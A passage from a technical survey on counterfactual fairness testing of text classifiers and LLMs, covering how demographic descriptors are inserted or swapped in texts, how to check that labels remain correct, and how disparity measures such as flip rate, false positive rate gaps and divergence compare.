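So far a changed label has counted as a fault. For some tasks, though, such as judging whether a joke is offensive, people from different groups disagree about the right label. In sociodemographic prompting, a researcher describes a person and asks the model to label the text as that person would, hoping to reproduce the range of human opinion without recruiting people from every group. Here the researcher may want the label to change, so a model that gives the same label for every group may be failing at the task.

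Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) carried out an early large study of the technique, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*. They asked 17 models how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate a text. The texts came from seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance (whether a text is for or against something).

Adding a profile of an annotator, one of the people who had labelled the texts, changed up to 80% of a model's labels. The 80% came from a small version of Dolly-V2, and most of the Dolly models predicted individual annotators' labels no better than random guessing. A weak model that changes most of its answers is probably just unstable. InstructGPT, one of the two best models, predicted individual annotators' toxicity ratings with 43% accuracy without their profiles and 44% with them. For sentiment, accuracy rose from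 34% to 37%. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the profile changed up to 35% of the labels. Beck and colleagues found no sign that models whose labels changed more also became more accurate.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) compared real demographic profiles with irrelevant ones that gave a height, a zodiac sign, a house number and a favourite colour. For GPT-4o and Claude, the irrelevant details sometimes moved the ratings more than the demographic ones did, so the size of a shift alone can't show that a model has taken on someone's perspective. The researchers still conclude that demographic profiles have more systematic effects, because the shifts varied with particular attributes.

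A better test is whether the labels move towards those of real people in the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, did this for 23 open-weight models and three tasks: the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. They had 43,402 ratings from 971 people, all on five-point scales. For each text, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the five ratings with the shares of a group's annotators who chose each one. Their score is

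s = 1 − (1/4) Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k = 1 to 4

where Pₖ is the model's total probability for rating k or lower, and Qₖ is the share of the group who gave rating k or lower. A perfect match scores 1. The effect of a profile, Δs, is the score with the profile minus the score without it.

One of their examples is a sarcastic comment about laws on women's bodies. Of four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the midpoint and one chose the most offensive rating. Without a profile, Llama 70B put most of its probability on the middle rating and the one above it, and scored about 0.64. With a woman's profile, it put 84% on "not offensive at all" and scored about 0.67. This counts as a slight improvement, although the model went from overrating the offence to underrating it and did not reproduce the women's disagreement either time.

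Leaving the identity out of the prompt doesn't make the models neutral raters. Their ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to those of men and women. Schäfer and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black annotators.

Adding a profile didn't correct this. In instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the average effect was close to zero. But the match improved for White annotators and men, and worsened for Black and Asian annotators and women. The losses were mostly on offensiveness, where the profile of a Black person lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.074. On politeness, profiles of these groups didn't lower the match.

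This may be because the profiles shifted the models' ratings by more than the groups' own ratings differed from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, while the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but the profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

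Each text had only about six ratings, so the opinion of "Black annotators" on a given comment often comes from one or two people. The averages cover many texts, and the researchers checked their main results with a measure that isn't affected by how spread out the ratings are. Still, the exact sizes of the gaps are less certain than their direction.

Giving a model a demographic profile can also raise its agreement with a group for reasons unrelated to that group. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) had five models label tweets as sexist or not. Adding "female" to GPT-4's instructions raised its agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but raised its agreement with men by almost as much, from 0.325 to 0.360. The instruction seems to have improved GPT-4's labeling of sexism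 in general. In GPT-3.5, the same instruction lowered agreement with both sexes.

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, found something similar for hate speech. Their three models tended to rate posts as more hateful than human annotators did, and the more accurate personas, such as the right-wing one, generally did this less. A right-wing persona may therefore score well because it offsets the models' general tendency to overrate hatefulness, rather than because it reproduces right-wing opinion faithfully.

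### How to recognise the placement in a paper

Titles and abstracts often don't make clear who the description is attached to, because researchers use "persona" in more than one sense. Gupta and colleagues mean an identity that the model adopts, Weeber and colleagues mean a description of the user, and Sorokovikova and colleagues use the word for both. To tell which is meant, the reader has to check the prompt, which is usually in a figure or an appendix.

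The sentence containing the descriptor usually shows who is being described. "You are a Hispanic person" assigns a persona to the model, while "I am" or "The user is" describes the user. A descriptor inside the story, comment or record that the model has to label describes a person in that text. Asking the model how a Hispanic person would rate the text is sociodemographic prompting, even if the model isn't told to adopt a persona.

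The position of the sentence in the prompt is a less reliable sign of whom it describes. Gupta and colleagues assigned the model its personas in the system prompt, but Sorokovikova and colleagues also put "I am a female" there in their grading experiment, where it described the user.

Pronouns can also mislead readers about who is being described. To check their main results, Occhipinti and colleagues used a second prompt written as an interview, in which the annotator states their own age, race or gender. This looks like a description of the user, but the model's task is to predict that annotator's rating. The scoring shows this, because the researchers compared the model's answers with ratings from the annotator's group. A test of whether a model serves users equally would judge its answers to all users by the same standard.

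## Making the edited text and checking that the correct label still holds

When the descriptor belongs to a person in the text, somebody has to write the edited version, and they may change too much or too little, for example by leaving one "his" in place after changing a man to a woman. Even an edit without such mistakes can change the correct label, in which case a classifier that gives both versions the same label is wrong about one.

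### Filling in a template

The simplest method is to write a sentence with a gap and fill it with different descriptors, as Dixon and colleagues did with "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". The template's writer decides whether it is toxic, so the correct label normally holds for every descriptor that fits the gap. For this reason, Garg and colleagues used such sentences alongside real comments.

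The usual problem with templates is that their sentences don't resemble the text the classifier will process in use. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) adds that methods based on templates and word lists are unlikely to uncover problems that the list's creators hadn't thought of. A classifier could treat all groups alike in six-word sentences but misclassify a rambling forum comment that mentions headscarves without using the word "Muslim".

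### Substituting listed words

Word substitution starts from real texts. A program looks for words on a list and replaces each with its partner, such as "he" with "she" or "gay" with "straight". The edited text keeps the length and messiness of the original, but the program ignores context, which is a serious problem in English.

Pronouns are the most common source of errors. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so no fixed rule can handle "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule". Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, gave two existing tools a sentence about a woman who bent over to kiss "her friends cheek". One produced "him friends cheek", and the other changed nothing. Leaving the text unchanged is worse in a way, because a classifier will nearly always give two identical texts the same label and so look fairer than it is.

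Singular "they" also takes a different verb form from "he", so simply swapping the pronouns produces phrases like "they already is thinking". Edits that change someone's gender to non-binary will therefore contain more bad grammar than edits that change men to women, and a drop in accuracy for non-binary people could come from the grammar alone.

Many identity words have other meanings. A program that replaces "white" with "Asian" will turn "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt", and one that swaps "black" and "white" will switch the sides in a description of a chess game. Some developers have therefore left both words off their lists, which avoids these errors but also drops two of the groups that a US test most needs. Garg and colleagues limited their measurements to comments of at most ten tokens, because substitutions make sense more often in short texts.

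Longer texts tend to contain several identity words that belong together. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives the example "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church." Changing only one word puts a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. Lohia's program therefore replaces identity words both one at a time and in combination, so "She is going to church" produces three new sentences, one with "he", one with "temple" and one with both. It filters out unrealistic results with a grammar checker and language models.

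A test of one attribute should change every word that expresses that attribute of that person and keep the other words the same. Generating every combination isn't quite right, because some combinations change more than one attribute. "He is going to temple" changes both gender and religion, so a changed label can't be traced to either.

Lohia also replaces some words that aren't about identity. If an explanation tool marks a word as important to the classifier's decision, the program may replace it with its opposite, so that "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman". The new sentence keeps the old label. This finds more changed predictions, but a classifier should react to the change from "polite" to "rude".

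### Having an LLM rewrite the text

An LLM can handle grammatical agreement and context much better than a word list can. Fryer and colleagues gave Google's LaMDA model instructions such as "make this not about Muslims" and took the best of up to 16 attempts. They removed identities instead of inserting them because they wanted to avoid having a model write new text about marginalised groups. This produces the same kind of pair in the opposite order. One rewrite changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed", a swap that no word list would have contained.

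They compared this method with three others on 200 comments that mentioned Islam. A usable edit had to be fluent, remove the reference to the identity, keep the original label and stay reasonably close to the original meaning.

| Method | Fluent | Identity removed | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Replacing listed words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting model | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
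| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

Word replacement did best here, partly because terms in one religion have close counterparts in another. On comments about Judaism, transgender people and other sexual minorities, replacement and LaMDA did about equally well, and between 35% and 51% of the edits were usable. These figures are from 2022, and current models edit text much better.

When LLM rewriting fails, it typically makes an unwanted change elsewhere in the text. One of LaMDA's rewrites turned a comment about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men. The result reads well, but the gender changed along with the religion. Strict instructions help prevent such changes, though someone still has to check the rewrites. The prompt for swapping patients' gender in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) lists the permitted changes, down to Reddit shorthand such as "28F" for a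 28-year-old woman, and tells the model to keep all other medical content exactly as written.

The choice of method also affects how unfair a classifier appears. Fryer and colleagues ran their usable pairs through Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. Its average score fell by 0.17 when they deleted the references to Islam, by 0.15 after LaMDA's rewrites, and by only 0.08 when they replaced Islamic terms with Christian ones. Replacement keeps the comment about religion, so the smaller drop may mean that the classifier gives higher scores to comments about religion in general. The comparison isn't exact, because a different subset of comments passed the quality check for each method.

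In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. Each post got four versions, one for each combination of the poster's and the other person's gender. Raters judged 97.2% of a sample of 100 rewrites to be internally consistent. In a separate check of 50 rewrites, all expressed the other person's intended gender, but only 92% expressed the poster's, probably because posters call themselves "I", which doesn't indicate gender.

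Even a flawless rewrite of this kind can change more than one thing. In one version of a post, a man refuses to move near his boyfriend's university, and in another he refuses to move near his girlfriend's. Three of the four models tested blamed him only when his partner was a woman. The cause could be the partner's gender or the change from a same-sex couple to a heterosexual one.

Comparing all four versions can separate these explanations. If models judged same-sex couples differently, the effect of the other person's gender would depend on the poster's gender. Sharma and colleagues found no significant dependence of this kind in any model. But many of the posts aren't about couples, so the average could hide an effect limited to couples.

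People also make mistakes when they edit text by hand. Qian and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 98,583 demographic edits, then had four experts audit 300 of them, with two experts reading each. At least one expert marked 25.7% of the edits as incomplete or incorrect, usually because a pronoun was left unchanged, as in a biography that now reads "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". The audit also found that 44.7% changed a fact, such as turning Queen Victoria into King Victor, and some edits had both problems. Changed facts hardly matter in a test of a toxicity classifier, but they would ruin a test of a misinformation classifier.

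### GPT-4 inserts race and gender into sentences about patients

*Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of using an LLM to insert the descriptions and then checking the results by hand. The researchers wanted to find information about patients' social circumstances in medical notes, since doctors rarely record it in a structured form. The labels cover employment, housing, transport, relationships, social support and whether the patient has a child under 18. In one task the model labels any mention of these, and in the other only mentions of a problem, such as unemployment.

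Privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending real notes to ChatGPT, so they had GPT-3.5 invent sentences. GPT-4 then added a race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, white or Hispanic) and a gender. For example, "Widower admits fears surrounding potential judgment" might then begin "Hispanic widower admits fears". The researchers checked the edited sentences by hand and kept 419 that mentioned a social circumstance, 253 of which mentioned a problem.

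They compared ChatGPT with versions of Flan-T5, a much smaller open model, that they had trained further on labelled medical notes. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model labelled the two versions differently.

| Task | Pairs | Flan-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 419 | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Mention of a problem | 253 | 9.9% | 18.2% |

Both differences between the models are statistically significant. ChatGPT also changed its label significantly more often when GPT-4 had inserted a female gender than a male one, though only in the first task. No other comparison within a model was significant.

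The models date from 2022 and 2023, so these rates can't be used to judge current systems. The design is still worth studying because the labels suit the test unusually well. A man's ethnicity doesn't affect whether he is a widower, and the manual validation confirmed that the edited sentences still mentioned a social circumstance.

Guevara and colleagues take the lower rate for Flan-T5 to suggest less bias, but it could equally mean that a model trained for the task is more stable in general. They didn't measure how often either model changed its label after an edit that added no demographic description. ChatGPT's labels changed most on sentences about social support (27 of 48), a category the researchers describe as especially hard to annotate. That fits with general instability, because a small edit is more likely to change a label that was already uncertain.

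The example in the GPT-4 prompt turns "Owner operator food truck" into "Asian woman owner operator of a food truck", which adds a descriptor but also fixes the grammar. If GPT-4 followed this example, some edited sentences were better English than their originals.

Each pair also has only one combination of race and gender. An edited sentence can be compared with its original, but comparing women with men means comparing different sentences. Inserting every combination into every sentence would have avoided this with little extra work.

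### When the correct label changes with the group

A changed prediction counts as a fault only if the correct label stayed the same. Garg and colleagues call pairs that should have different labels asymmetric counterfactuals, such as the insult "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Requiring equal scores could harm the more vulnerable group, since the classifier would have to either miss the insult or flag harmless remarks about straight people.

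In medicine, a patient's sex can change which diagnosis is most probable. Suppose the symptoms fit two conditions equally well, and the first is twice as common as the second among men but half as common among women. The probability of the first condition is then 2/3 for a man and 1/3 for a woman.

*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the patient's gender in 50 real hospital notes and scored GPT-4o's suggestions for both versions against the diagnosis at discharge. But the swapped patient never existed, so the original diagnosis may not be correct for the edited note. It still holds if the note contains a decisive test result. If the note contains only symptoms, part of any drop in accuracy after the swap could come from sound reasoning about how common each disease is in men and women.

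Prevalence figures can also contain old biases. Doctors have historically underdiagnosed anorexia in men, so a model that relies on recorded rates may repeat their mistake. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* sensibly addresses this by including both clear and ambiguous cases. The clear cases fully meet the official criteria for anorexia, so the diagnosis should be the same for any patient. In the ambiguous cases, it's harder to say how much the patient's sex should affect the diagnosis.

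Political affiliation can be direct evidence for a label, so adding it can change the correct answer. If a classifier has to identify which US party Sam supports from the sentence "Sam came home from the count smiling", the correct answer is "unknown". If the edited sentence describes Sam as "a lifelong Republican", the correct answer is "Republican". A classifier that ignored the descriptor would look fair because its answer stayed the same, but it would fail to identify Sam's party when the text included it.

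Often a demographic group is only statistically associated with a label. *Belief-Sim* (2026), for example, studies predictions of how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation, where demographic information may be somewhat relevant. The paper notes among its limitations that changed predictions in this task don't always indicate stereotyping, and that a low rate of change doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model can pick up demographic effects through related beliefs. Using a statistical association might raise accuracy and still be unfair to people who don't fit the pattern, so whether to use it is also a moral question, which checking the texts can't settle.

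Researchers sometimes assume, without much argument, that good answers should be similar for both groups. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) ask a model how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, then ask the same about straight men. The model fails the test if its answers aren't similar enough. But a thoughtful answer about gay men might discuss stigma that straight men don't face, so a failure may only reflect a real difference between the groups' experiences.

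### Restricting, relabelling and excluding

Garg and colleagues dealt with asymmetry by focusing on non-toxic texts. They reasoned that a toxic comment is often toxic because of the particular group it attacks, so most substitutions would make it harmless, while a harmless comment stays harmless under most substitutions. Fryer and colleagues made the same choice after finding many comments that were toxic only because they contained a slur.

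The rule has exceptions, such as a harmless mention of "black power" that becomes "white power". The larger problem is that it limits the test to false positives. A classifier that catches abuse of Christians but misses the same abuse of Muslims would pass. Toxic templates such as "I hate all ___" can test for some of these misses, because they are hostile to whichever group goes in the blank. The restriction also has no obvious equivalent for tasks such as diagnosis, where no single label is sure to stay correct after the edit.

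A more general remedy is to have people label the edited texts. For *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of whether models can tell whom a pronoun refers to, three people labelled each of 2,585 original texts and every edited version. The researchers discarded any set with an invalid edit. They also removed texts about real people and balanced the genders, which left 1,002 sets of four. Relabelling on this scale is expensive, but it gives each version its own correct label, so accuracy can be meaningfully measured on both the original and edited texts.

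Human labels are noisy, though. If raters choose between two labels and are right 90% of the time, two independent labels of the same text will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). It's more efficient to show raters both versions and ask whether they should have the same label, as Fryer and colleagues did.

Whether the correct label still holds also depends on who judges it. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), raters judged whether the ideal answers to paired medical questions would differ. Health equity experts expected a difference more often than physicians did. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they found more bias in pairs where the model's answers differed. There was no clear relationship when they thought the ideal answers differed, so a difference between the model's answers was a useful warning sign only for the first group of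 pairs.

Even in a set of pairs built for such a test, the correct answer will differ between the two versions of some pairs. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that the answers should be the same for 91% of the pairs. If the other 9% stayed in the test, a model that answered them correctly would appear unfair on those pairs.

The remaining option is to exclude cases where the attribute is relevant. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) uses only medical questions whose answers don't depend on sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and two medical experts verified them. *EQUITRIAGE* likewise removes sex-linked conditions from its pairs. This works well for clear cases but not when relevance is a matter of degree, as with a heart condition that is somewhat more common in men.

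The evidence suggests that LLMs are unreliable at deciding what to exclude. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) had models judge whether the patient's gender was relevant or necessary to a case. Llama-3.1-8B called it relevant in 0% of neurology cases when playing a woman, 33.3% when playing a man and 50% when given no gender. GPT-4.1 was more consistent, but in one setting it judged gender relevant to 20% of infectious disease cases and necessary to 40%, which is contradictory because anything necessary to a case is also relevant to it.

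### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

In a 2019 law review article, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued for an old objection to changing race in isolation. If race is a social construct, it consists partly of how a society treats people and what it takes their names, families and neighbourhoods to mean. Little of race remains to switch if all of that is removed, but if it is kept, changing race changes almost everything else too.

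Garg and colleagues reply that they only change words in a text, not anyone's race. If the classifier's score changes by more than its normal variation between runs, the new word caused the change.

This is a good reply, but accepting it greatly narrows what the test shows. The test measures the effect of a word, which may be weak evidence of how a classifier treats Black patients whose notes never state their race but mention a postcode, an insurer and a church. This matters less for a toxicity classifier, because people often name groups in comments, and how the classifier reacts to those names is a large part of what we want to know.

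The same objection applies when someone has to decide whether the correct label still holds. A classifier might have to rate how powerful Marcus is in a story where he keeps both hands on the dashboard while a police officer walks up to the car. If the story adds that Marcus is Black, many American readers will see a man protecting himself from a known danger, but if it adds that he is White, they may just see someone nervous. The other words are identical, but they no longer describe quite the same situation. Whether both versions should get the same label depends on what race means in that setting, which is what Kohler-Hausmann said such tests leave out.

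One alternative is to let the rest of the text change as it plausibly would. For *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, raters judged how likely it was that the same person had written the edited text in a parallel world where one characteristic was different, and the average score was 4.44 out of 5. This approach addresses the objection more fully, but it creates a problem for a fairness test because the edited text then depends on somebody's idea of how a person's life would differ if they were another race. If an LLM supplies that idea, its stereotypes enter the test.

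Changing only the demographic words is probably still the better default for a classifier, as long as the conclusion is only about how it responds to those words. If the correct label is the same for both texts, a changed prediction means the classifier got at least one of them wrong, and showing this doesn't require a theory of race.

### Checks before testing any model

Most of these problems are visible in the texts themselves, so researchers can find them before running a classifier.

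1. **List every word that changed.** A program can compare the two versions and flag any change beyond the descriptor and the grammar it requires. This would catch pairs that are still identical, as well as additions like "of a" in the food truck sentence.
2. **Look for leftovers.** Search for old pronouns, names and family terms, and check that each person's group is clear and consistent from beginning to end.
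3. **Have people read a random sample without knowing which version is the original.** They should say which group the person belongs to and whether the text sounds natural. An LLM can check the rest, as one did for call transcripts in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), but its judgements need comparing with those of the human readers first.
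4. **Compare error rates between groups.** If 10% of the edits for non-binary people are ungrammatical and only 1% of those for women, the test will partly measure the classifier's reaction to bad grammar.
5. **Decide which pairs are asymmetric before seeing any predictions.** Otherwise it's too easy to excuse the pairs that a favoured model got wrong. People who know the task and people from the groups concerned should both have a say, and the published results should include the number of pairs removed and the reasons.
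6. **Check enough pairs for the size of the effect.** If readers find no errors in 100 randomly chosen pairs, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since a set with that many errors would produce a clean sample about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With such a sample, faulty edits could account for a flip rate of 2%.

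## Measuring the difference between groups

Once the edited texts pass these checks, the classifier labels every version, and the researcher summarizes the paired labels in a few numbers. The same labels can show equal treatment of groups on one measure and unequal treatment on another.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and gets 80 of 100 unedited texts right. A researcher then makes two versions of every text, one with "man" inserted and one with "woman".

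| Inserted word | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy | Accuracy change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0 | 20% |
| woman | 8 | 2 | 74% | −6 points | 10% |

Going by accuracy, only "woman" causes a problem. Going by the flip rate, "man" is twice as disruptive.

### Accuracy change and flip rate

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on an unrelated task, has convenient names for the two counts. A fix is a wrong answer that becomes right, and a break is a right answer that becomes wrong. Over N texts,

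accuracy change = (fixes − breaks) / N

flip rate = (labels that change) / N

With two possible labels, every changed label either corrects an error or introduces one. With three or more, a change can also replace one wrong label with another, for example when "low" becomes "neutral" but the correct label is "high". Such a change raises the flip rate but doesn't affect accuracy.

Because fixes and breaks cancel out, the accuracy change hides all 20 labels that changed with "man".

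The flip rate does not measure the direction of the changes, so a model with fewer flips can still have a larger net difference between groups. In *EQUITRIAGE*, which swapped emergency patients' gender, Nemotron-3-Super gave the two versions different urgency levels in 43.8% of pairs, compared with 12.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But Nemotron's changes went almost equally both ways. For every 100 flips that made the man's case less urgent, 92 made the woman's less urgent, compared with 215 for DeepSeek. Subtracting one direction from the other leaves a net disadvantage for women in about 4.4% of DeepSeek's pairs, and for men in about 1.8% of Nemotron's.

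The flip rate also barely responds to small effects if the model samples its answers at random instead of always giving the likeliest one. For a task with two labels, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive

expected flip rate = ½(f₀ + f₁) + δ²

Here f₀ and f₁ are the rates at which each version's label changes when the model labels the same text again, and δ is the descriptor's effect on the probability of a label. Suppose a model calls a character powerful with probability 0.5 if the character is a man and 0.6 if the character is a woman. Relabelling alone changes the answer 50% of the time for the man and 48% for the woman, an average of 49%. The expected flip rate between the versions is 50%, so the 10-point difference in treatment adds only 1 point (δ²).

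### False positive rate gap

For a toxicity classifier, the false positive rate gap of group g is its false positive rate minus the mean rate over all K groups:

gap(g) = FPR(g) − (1/K) Σₕ FPR(h)

If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about Christians, 10% of those about Jews and 25% of those about Muslims, the mean is 15% and the groups' differences from it are −5, −5 and +10 percentage points. Unlike the flip rate, these differences show which group fares worse.

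A test limited to harmless comments can't show whether the classifier overlooks abuse. When Czarnowska and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on template sentences, one classifier had an unusual rate of false negatives, but not of false positives, for sentences about cisgender people (those whose gender matches their sex recorded at birth). Reporting only false positives would have missed this problem.

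Some researchers divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. Rates of 1% and 2% then give the same ratio as rates of 20% and 40%, although the difference is one extra mistake per hundred harmless comments in the first case and 20 in the second. Czarnowska and colleagues argue that such ratios are hard to interpret without the original rates.

### Measures that use scores and probabilities

All the measures so far depend on the final label, so they miss any change in a score that doesn't cross the threshold. Garg and colleagues therefore compare the scores themselves. Their counterfactual token fairness gap for a text x is the mean score difference over its counterfactual pairs:

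gap(x) = average over x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where x′ runs over the versions of x with other identity words. The gap for a dataset is the average over its texts. Their ordinary toxicity classifier had a gap of 0.140 on short, harmless forum comments.

Taking the absolute value prevents opposite shifts from cancelling out, but it discards their direction. An average of 0.14 could come from a moderate shift in every pair or from a complete reversal in 14% of them.

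A gap of zero doesn't mean the scores are right. In one experiment, Garg and colleagues replaced every listed identity word with the same placeholder. This guaranteed a gap of zero, because the classifier couldn't tell those groups apart. But it gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a 61% chance of being toxic, though neither sentence is.

An LLM that chooses among several labels gives each of them a probability. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole set of probabilities before the edit, P, with the set after it, Q:

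JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ Pₖ log₂(Pₖ/Mₖ) + ½ Σₖ Qₖ log₂(Qₖ/Mₖ), with Mₖ = ½(Pₖ + Qₖ)

The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. In the earlier two-label example, the leading label's probability fell from 0.73 to 0.55 without a flip, which gives a divergence of 0.026.

That number is hard to interpret, since few people know whether 0.026 is large. It would also be the same if the probability had risen from 0.55 to 0.73. And computing it requires the model's probabilities, which, as *Compared to What?* notes, aren't available for some commercial models, including Claude.

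A signed regression coefficient restores the direction. *Compared to What?* applies one to short biographies of professors and nurses. The score is the log-odds that the model answers "professor", and Δᵢ is the score of biography i with its gender swapped minus its score without the swap. The swap direction dᵢ is +1 for a man changed to a woman and −1 for a woman changed to a man. The model is

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

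where εᵢ is whatever the swap direction doesn't explain. Because dᵢ is always +1 or −1, the least-squares estimate of β is just the average of dᵢΔᵢ.

For Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.5, so changing the person in a biography to a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.61. If the model had been evenly split on a biography, its probability of "professor" would drop from 50% to about 38%. Very few biographies were that close. The scores had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, and gender swaps changed the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. The shift was consistent but almost never changed the label, so it matters more if someone uses the scores, for example to rank candidates, than if they use only the labels.

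The coefficient β does not capture effects that cancel out. If a descriptor raised the scores of half the texts and lowered the scores of the other half by the same amount, β would be zero but the average divergence would not. β also requires two opposite directions, such as male to female and female to male. Nineteen identities have no natural order, so each would need its own coefficient relative to some baseline.

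### What each group is compared with

Most published measures are variations on a few ideas. Czarnowska and colleagues went through 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 measures that met their criteria, of which 22 fit a common scheme. Each of these starts with a score for every group, such as accuracy or the probability of a label, and then compares the scores in one of three ways. With s₁, …, s_K as the group scores and d as a comparison such as the absolute difference, the forms are

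pairwise: the average of d(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs of groups

background: the average of d(b, sᵢ) over groups, where b is the score of some background

multi-group: d(s₁, …, s_K), a single comparison of all the scores, such as their range

The background can be all the texts, a privileged group or the unedited texts. To see how much the choice matters, suppose an attribute has five groups, and accuracy is 80% for four of them, 70% for the fifth and 90% on the unedited texts.

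| Comparison | Calculation | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of groups | 4 of the 10 pairs differ by 10 | 4.0 |
| Average of the groups (78%) | (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 8) / 5 | 3.2 |
| One of the groups at 80% | (0 + 0 + 0 + 10) / 4 | 2.5 |
| The group at 70% | (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 | 10.0 |
| Unedited texts | (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 20) / 5 | 12.0 |
| Highest minus lowest | 80 − 70 | 10.0 |

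The results range from 2.5 to 12 points for the same classifier and texts, depending on the comparison. All of them are correct, but they measure different things. Readers need the comparison with the unedited texts to see that accuracy fell for every group, and a comparison among the groups to see that it fell further for one of them. They learn little from a paper that reports "a disparity of 2.5 points" without naming the comparison.

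Each form also has a counterfactual version, which compares the variants of each text before averaging. The order matters when the comparison ignores the sign of the difference. In the example with "man", comparing the two accuracies gives zero, but comparing the labels text by text gives 20%.

Adding gaps up instead of averaging them can also cause confusion. The measure that Dixon and colleagues introduced for their identity terms adds up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. Adding up the differences from the average in the table gives 16, while averaging them gives 3.2. A longer list of terms would tend to raise the total even if the classifier were no less fair. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that many later papers relied exclusively on this measure and its counterpart for false negatives. However, an average can hide a large loss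 for one group. If one group out of twenty loses 20 points and the others lose nothing, the average loss is one point.

Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the result for every group, with its sign. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend this, together with at least one measure based on labels and one based on probabilities. Of the 15 multi-group measures they tested, only two keep the direction of the difference.

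### Variance within attributes

Jaipersaud and colleagues averaged the variance in accuracy within each attribute over their five attributes. In the usual form for a sample, the variance for an attribute with K groups is

V = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (accuracy of the group − mean accuracy of the K groups)²

Suppose mentioning any identity lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%. Each group's accuracy then equals the mean for its attribute, so the variance is zero despite the 10-point drop. The variance measures only differences among the inserted groups, so it should appear next to the accuracy change for each group.

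It also combines attributes with different numbers of groups. In the short-story experiment, disability has two groups and gender has five. If disabled characters are 10 points behind able-bodied ones, the variance for disability is 50 squared points. If one gender is 10 points behind the other four, the variance for gender is only 20. The same shortfall for one group counts two and a half times as much for disability as for gender because gender has more groups. Dividing by K instead of K − 1 narrows the difference, giving variances of 25 and 16.

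Chance errors also inflate the variance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that if the groups' errors are independent,

expected V = true variance + average of the groups' sampling variances

With 60 texts per group and a true accuracy of 80%, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 60, or about 27 squared points. So five groups that the classifier treats identically would be expected to show more variance than the 20 squared points from a real shortfall for one gender. The inflation is smaller, but still present, when every group appears in the same texts, because a difficult text then lowers accuracy for all of them.

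The remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) give a version that sets any negative result to zero. Lum and colleagues add a second correction for confidence intervals made by resampling the data, because resampling adds its own noise. On a standard income dataset, only the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant disparities between groups.

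### Could the difference be chance?

The fall from 80% to 74% for "woman" comes from ten changed labels, eight breaks and two fixes. McNemar's exact test uses only these ten. If the descriptor had no effect, each changed label would be equally likely to be a break or a fix, and the probability of two or fewer fixes would be (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024, or about 0.055. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.11, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time.

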